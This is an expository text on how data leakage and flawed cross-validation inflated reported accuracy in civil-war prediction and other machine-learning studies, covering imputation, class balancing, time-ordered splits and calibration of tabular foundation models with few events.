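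Two independent letters followed in 2017, as the journal's editor recounts in *Adventures in Replication* (Gill, 2019). One became a comment by Wang (2018), who noticed that the area under the published curve for the forest was visibly larger than 0.91. The area was 0.97 because Muchlinski and colleagues had drawn the curve for a forest fitted to all the data and scored on the same data. Neunhoeffer and Sternberg, in *How Cross-Validation Can Go Wrong and What to Do About It*, found the same error.

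Both letters also found that the predictions for the newer data were random. The newer data lacked many of the variables that the forest needed, so the code drew probabilities at random from the forest's predictions for the original data and assigned them to the new cases. The forest "predicted" some onsets only because its probabilities were generally far too high. Wang calculated a mean predicted risk of 34% under cross-validation, when the event rate was 1.6%.

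The letters disagreed about whether the forest was better. Wang accepted its cross-validated AUC of 0.91 and reported a higher one, 0.94, for boosted trees. Neunhoeffer and Sternberg concluded that the forest offered no substantial improvement. They fitted it to the years up to 1989 and tested it on 1990 to 2000, using the area under the precision–recall curve, which plots positive predictive value against sensitivity. An uninformative ranking gets an area about equal to the event rate. The forest's area was 0.43 on the training data and 0.07 on the later years. The later figure is still several times the event rate, so the forest had some predictive value, but far less than the training score suggested.

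Muchlinski, Siroky and colleagues (2018) published a reply with revised code in *Seeing the Forest through the Trees*. The revised code still contained another error, which had not been identified in either letter. Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, traced it to how Muchlinski and colleagues had filled in missing values. Leakage is a relationship between the predictors and the outcome that exists only because of how the data were collected, sampled or prepared, and that will be absent when the model is used.

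About 17% of the original data were missing. The forest's most important variable, agricultural exports as a share of the economy, was missing in half of the cases. Muchlinski and colleagues imputed the missing values with a program that used the outcome as well as the other variables. Countries with and without an onset overlapped considerably in the recorded values but were completely separate in the imputed ones. This leakage of the outcome helped the forest more than it helped logistic regression, because a forest can associate a narrow range of values with peace, while a logistic regression can only raise or lower the predicted risk steadily along the variable.

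Wang had used the same imputed data, so every test fold in Wang's cross-validation contained values imputed using the outcome. The data in a 2017 paper by Colaresi and Mahmood also contained such values. Kapoor and Narayanan repeated all three analyses with training and test data imputed separately. The table gives AUCs from the appendix to an earlier version of their paper, *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* (2022).

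| Analysis | Test onsets | Best logistic regression, reported | Best logistic regression, corrected | Best tree-based model, reported | Best tree-based model, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muchlinski and colleagues, newer data | 19 | 0.90 | 0.68 | 0.94 | 0.64 |
| Colaresi and Mahmood, years after 1988 | 29 | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Wang, cross-validation | 116 | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.94 | 0.82 |

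In Wang's comparison, the advantage of the tree-based models fell from 0.14 to 0.01. The corrected analysis also had 777 fewer cases, because their outcomes were missing and the imputed data had recorded them as peace.

The corrections remove the evidence that tree-based models are much better, but they don't prove that the two kinds of model are equally good. The fixed-model formula gives 95% intervals of about ±0.04 for an AUC near 0.8 with 116 independent onsets, ±0.09 for an AUC of 0.75 with 29 onsets, and ±0.12 for an AUC of 0.64 with 19 onsets. The first row of the table is especially weak evidence because more than 95% of the values in the newer data were missing, and 70 of the 90 variables had no values.

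Some leakage may also remain in the corrected results for Colaresi and Mahmood and for Wang. Kapoor and Narayanan imputed the test data separately from the training data but with the same program, which requires the outcome of every case. They describe these AUCs as possible upper bounds, because a forecaster who receives cases one at a time could not impute them as a batch.

Kapoor and Narayanan examined 12 papers on predicting civil war that had shared their data and code. They found leakage in four, the same four that had claimed a clear advantage for complex models. In one of them, by Kaufman and colleagues, some predictors were records of ongoing wars. Removing these predictors lowered the best complex model's accuracy from 99.0% to 97.4%, slightly below the 97.5% achieved by predicting that each year's outcome would be the same as the previous year's.

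Nine of the 12 papers gave no interval or significance test for their comparisons. The test set in a paper by Blair and Sambanis had only 11 onsets among 15,744 cases. The paper's preferred model had an AUC of 0.85, but bootstrapping the test cases gave a 95% interval of 0.66 to 0.95, and the model was not significantly better than any of four alternatives.

### Errors that raise every fold's score

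An error that adds the same amount to every fold's score doesn't change the differences between folds, so neither more folds nor repeated shuffling would reveal it. Leakage can also make the folds' scores more similar, because a score close to its maximum has less room to vary. With 116 onsets in ten folds, each fold has about 12. If the model's scores are normally distributed, the AUC of one fold has a standard deviation of about 0.06 when the true AUC is 0.81, but only 0.03 when leakage has raised the measured AUC to 0.94.

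In a simulation with one predictor, Kapoor and Narayanan show how much joint imputation can inflate measured accuracy. They generated 1,000 events and 1,000 non-events, with the predictor one standard deviation higher on average for events, so that the best possible classifier would be right 69% of the time. They then deleted some of the predictor's values and imputed the training and test halves together. The measured accuracy rose as they deleted more values, because each imputed value carried information about the outcome. With 95% of the values deleted, a classifier should have been right at most 51% of the time, barely better than guessing.

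Leakage also occurs when analysts balance the classes before dividing the data. Suppose a data set has 20 events and 980 non-events, and an analyst copies the events until there are also 980 of them. If the data are then divided into folds, almost every event in each fold has copies in the other folds. A one-nearest-neighbour classifier matches the event to a copy, so its sensitivity is close to 100% in every fold, even if the predictors are pure noise.

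Discarding non-events before the split causes a different problem, which Neunhoeffer and Sternberg demonstrated with 90 noise predictors and an event rate of 5%. They fitted forests to 1,500 cases and kept 500 for testing. Ten-fold cross-validation gave nearly correct scores, even when they balanced only the training part of each round. When they balanced the data before making the folds, all the scores were too high. Half the cases in the test folds were then events, which raises F1 and the area under the precision–recall curve. It doesn't raise the AUC, which may have been too high by chance, since they used a single balanced sample of about 150 cases.

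Tuning a classifier on the test folds also raises its average score, just as reporting the best of many classifiers does. Neunhoeffer and Sternberg suggest that the ambiguity of the term "cross-validation" makes this mistake easier. They found 42 articles in three leading political science journals that used the term. In 17 it meant a way to tune a model, and in 11 a way to estimate its error. For the civil-war data, however, tuning explains little of the inflated score. Wang's boosted trees had an AUC of 0.94 when tuned and scored on the same folds, and Kapoor and Narayanan still got 0.94 on the leaked data when they separated tuning from scoring.

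Related cases can raise the scores even if the analyst prepares the data correctly. Suppose a patient makes five visits and the analyst assigns visits to ten folds at random. When one visit is in the test fold, the chance that at least one of the other four is in the training data is 1 − 0.1⁴, or 99.99%. A flexible model can identify the patient from details that hardly change, such as age, diagnoses and past prescriptions, and then predict the outcome recorded for the other visits. This happens in every fold, so all the scores overstate how well the model would predict outcomes for new patients. Kapoor and Narayanan cite a study that claimed to predict gene mutations in new patients from tissue images, but its training and test data contained images of the same patients.

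Leakage is widespread. Kapoor and Narayanan collected 22 reviews from 17 scientific fields, which together identified it in 294 papers. They regard this as a lower bound, since most of the reviews looked only at the text of the papers. Nobody could have found the errors in the civil-war studies without the code.

### Grouped, nested and time-ordered splits

Grouped cross-validation assigns whole people, countries or hospitals to folds, so related cases never appear in both the training and test data. The number of people with an event then limits the number of useful folds, even if each person has many visits with an event. Whether to group depends on how the model will be used. A hospital that wants to predict for new patients should group by patient. A forecaster predicting next year's wars in the same countries can legitimately use each country's past, so holding out whole countries would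 make the test harder than the real task.

Nested cross-validation, which chooses the settings within each outer training set, can also protect against leakage from imputation and balancing if the analyst repeats those steps there. It can't remove leakage that occurred before cross-validation, as in the imputed data that Wang used.

Time-ordered splits train on earlier cases and test on later ones. In the walk-forward version, the training period grows with each round. If the first training period has w time points and each test block has d, round k trains on time points 1 to w + (k − 1)d and tests on the next d. The sliding-window version trains on only the most recent w time points. When the outcome takes time to appear, the analyst should leave a gap at least as long as that delay between the training period and the test block, as Coley and colleagues did with their 90-day outcome.

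Splitting the civil-war data by time changed which model looked best. Kapoor and Narayanan trained models on the years before 1988 and tested them on the years after it. The AUC of the best boosted trees fell from 0.82 under ordinary cross-validation to 0.77, while that of the best logistic regression went from 0.81 to 0.80. Random folds may have favoured the trees by placing neighbouring years of the same country in both training and test data. But only about a quarter of the onsets were in the later period, and with so few, chance alone could easily produce a difference of 0.05. The world may also have changed after the Cold War in ways that made the trees' predictions worse by more than those of logistic regression.

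Time-ordered folds can also contain only events or only non-events. Hespeler, Moriano and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal cross-validation impacts multivariate time series subsequence anomaly detection evaluation*, recorded a car's internal signals while they switched a component on and off to imitate an intermittent fault. About half of the time points fell within a fault, but there were only 11 separate faults, six in the power injector and five in the spark plug.

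Hespeler and colleagues tested eight classifiers with three to nine time-ordered folds and test blocks of 150 time points. Spark-plug faults lasted 156 time points on average, so a test block could lie entirely inside one fault or entirely between two. The share of faulty time points in a fold ranged from 0% to 100%. They dropped folds with only one class because the area under the precision–recall curve is undefined for them. Such folds were especially common with sliding windows and many folds. Stratifying would have avoided one-class folds but broken the time order.

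Sliding windows gave higher scores than walk-forward splits, with a median area of 0.78 against 0.61 for three folds and 0.76 against 0.62 for nine. Hespeler and colleagues conclude that sliding windows are the more effective method of evaluation, but higher scores don't show this, because a good validation method is one whose scores match future performance. The two methods' test folds also had different proportions of faulty time points, and a higher proportion gives even an uninformative classifier a larger area. The very small p-values for the difference depend on treating the fold scores as independent, although all of the scores come from the same 11 faults.

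When events are few, time-ordered folds work best if the analyst sets their boundaries by the number of separate events rather than by equal lengths of time. Data with only five or six events may support just one later test period, and its result will be imprecise.

### Pretrained models with about six events

Correct splits don't add events, and one hope is that pretrained models can make up for the shortage. A tabular foundation model is a neural network pretrained on many simulated tables. It takes the training data as a prompt and returns a risk for each new case without fitting any coefficients to those data. *Tabular foundation models are not a shortcut to calibrated clinical risk prediction* (Ebrahim, 2026) compared three of them, TabPFN-3.5, TabICLv2 and Mitra-v2, with a penalised logistic regression designed to stay stable with few events. The comparison used a simulation that was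 registered in October 2026, before the main run.

For each scenario, Ebrahim drew at least 150 fresh training samples from a simulated population in which every patient's true risk was known. The results show directly how models vary from sample to sample. Cross-validation and the bootstrap can only approximate this variation, and the results don't show how well they do so.

The smallest scenario had 200 patients and an event rate of 3%, so a sample would contain about six events on average, and between 2 and 11 about 97% of the time. The pretrained models had their clearest advantage here. When the true log-odds were a weighted sum of the predictors, the logistic regression's predictions differed from the actual risk among patients with the same prediction by 0.019 on average, a large error when the mean risk is 0.03. Across four types of relationship between predictors and outcome, TabPFN-3.5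 reduced the average error by 0.005 to 0.008. TabICLv2 was also clearly better in all four, although 200 patients is below its recommended minimum of 300. Mitra-v2 was clearly better in two.

A hospital with one such sample, containing six events, could hardly confirm the improvement. At most six cross-validation folds can contain an event. If a classifier detects four of the six events, the 95% Wilson interval for its sensitivity is 0.30 to 0.90.

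Larger samples helped less than one might expect. Ebrahim called a model weakly calibrated if, within fixed tolerances, its mean predicted risk was close to the true mean and its predicted risks were neither too extreme nor too moderate. With 3,000 patients and an event rate of 3%, or about 90 events, logistic regression, TabPFN-3.5 and Mitra-v2 were weakly calibrated in only 35% to 50% of samples. At event rates of 10% and 30%, they were weakly calibrated in 63% to 83%. Part of the difficulty is the small number of events. The logistic regression sets its mean predicted risk equal to the event rate in the sample, and with 3,000 patients this rate differs from the true 3% by more than the tolerance of 0.003 in about a third of samples.

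TabICLv2 did much worse in these larger samples, and only 1% to 3% of them gave a weakly calibrated model. Its mean predicted risk was about 0.024 when the true mean was 0.03. Much of the error appears to come from a default setting that makes its predictions more extreme. Every refit uses the same setting, so agreement between refits would not reveal the problem. Comparing predicted with observed events might reveal it, but this is uncertain. The model would predict about 70 events where 90 are expected, and the observed number would vary around 90 with a standard deviation of 9.

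None of the models predicted risk accurately when the event rate changed between populations. In data on sepsis patients, 4.9% of the training group and 19% of the test group died, and all the models predicted risks that were far too low. Adjusting the predictions with data from 500 patients in the test group reduced the average error from 0.12–0.14 to about 0.03. Those 500 patients included about 95 deaths, whereas 500 patients at an event rate of 3% would include only 15.
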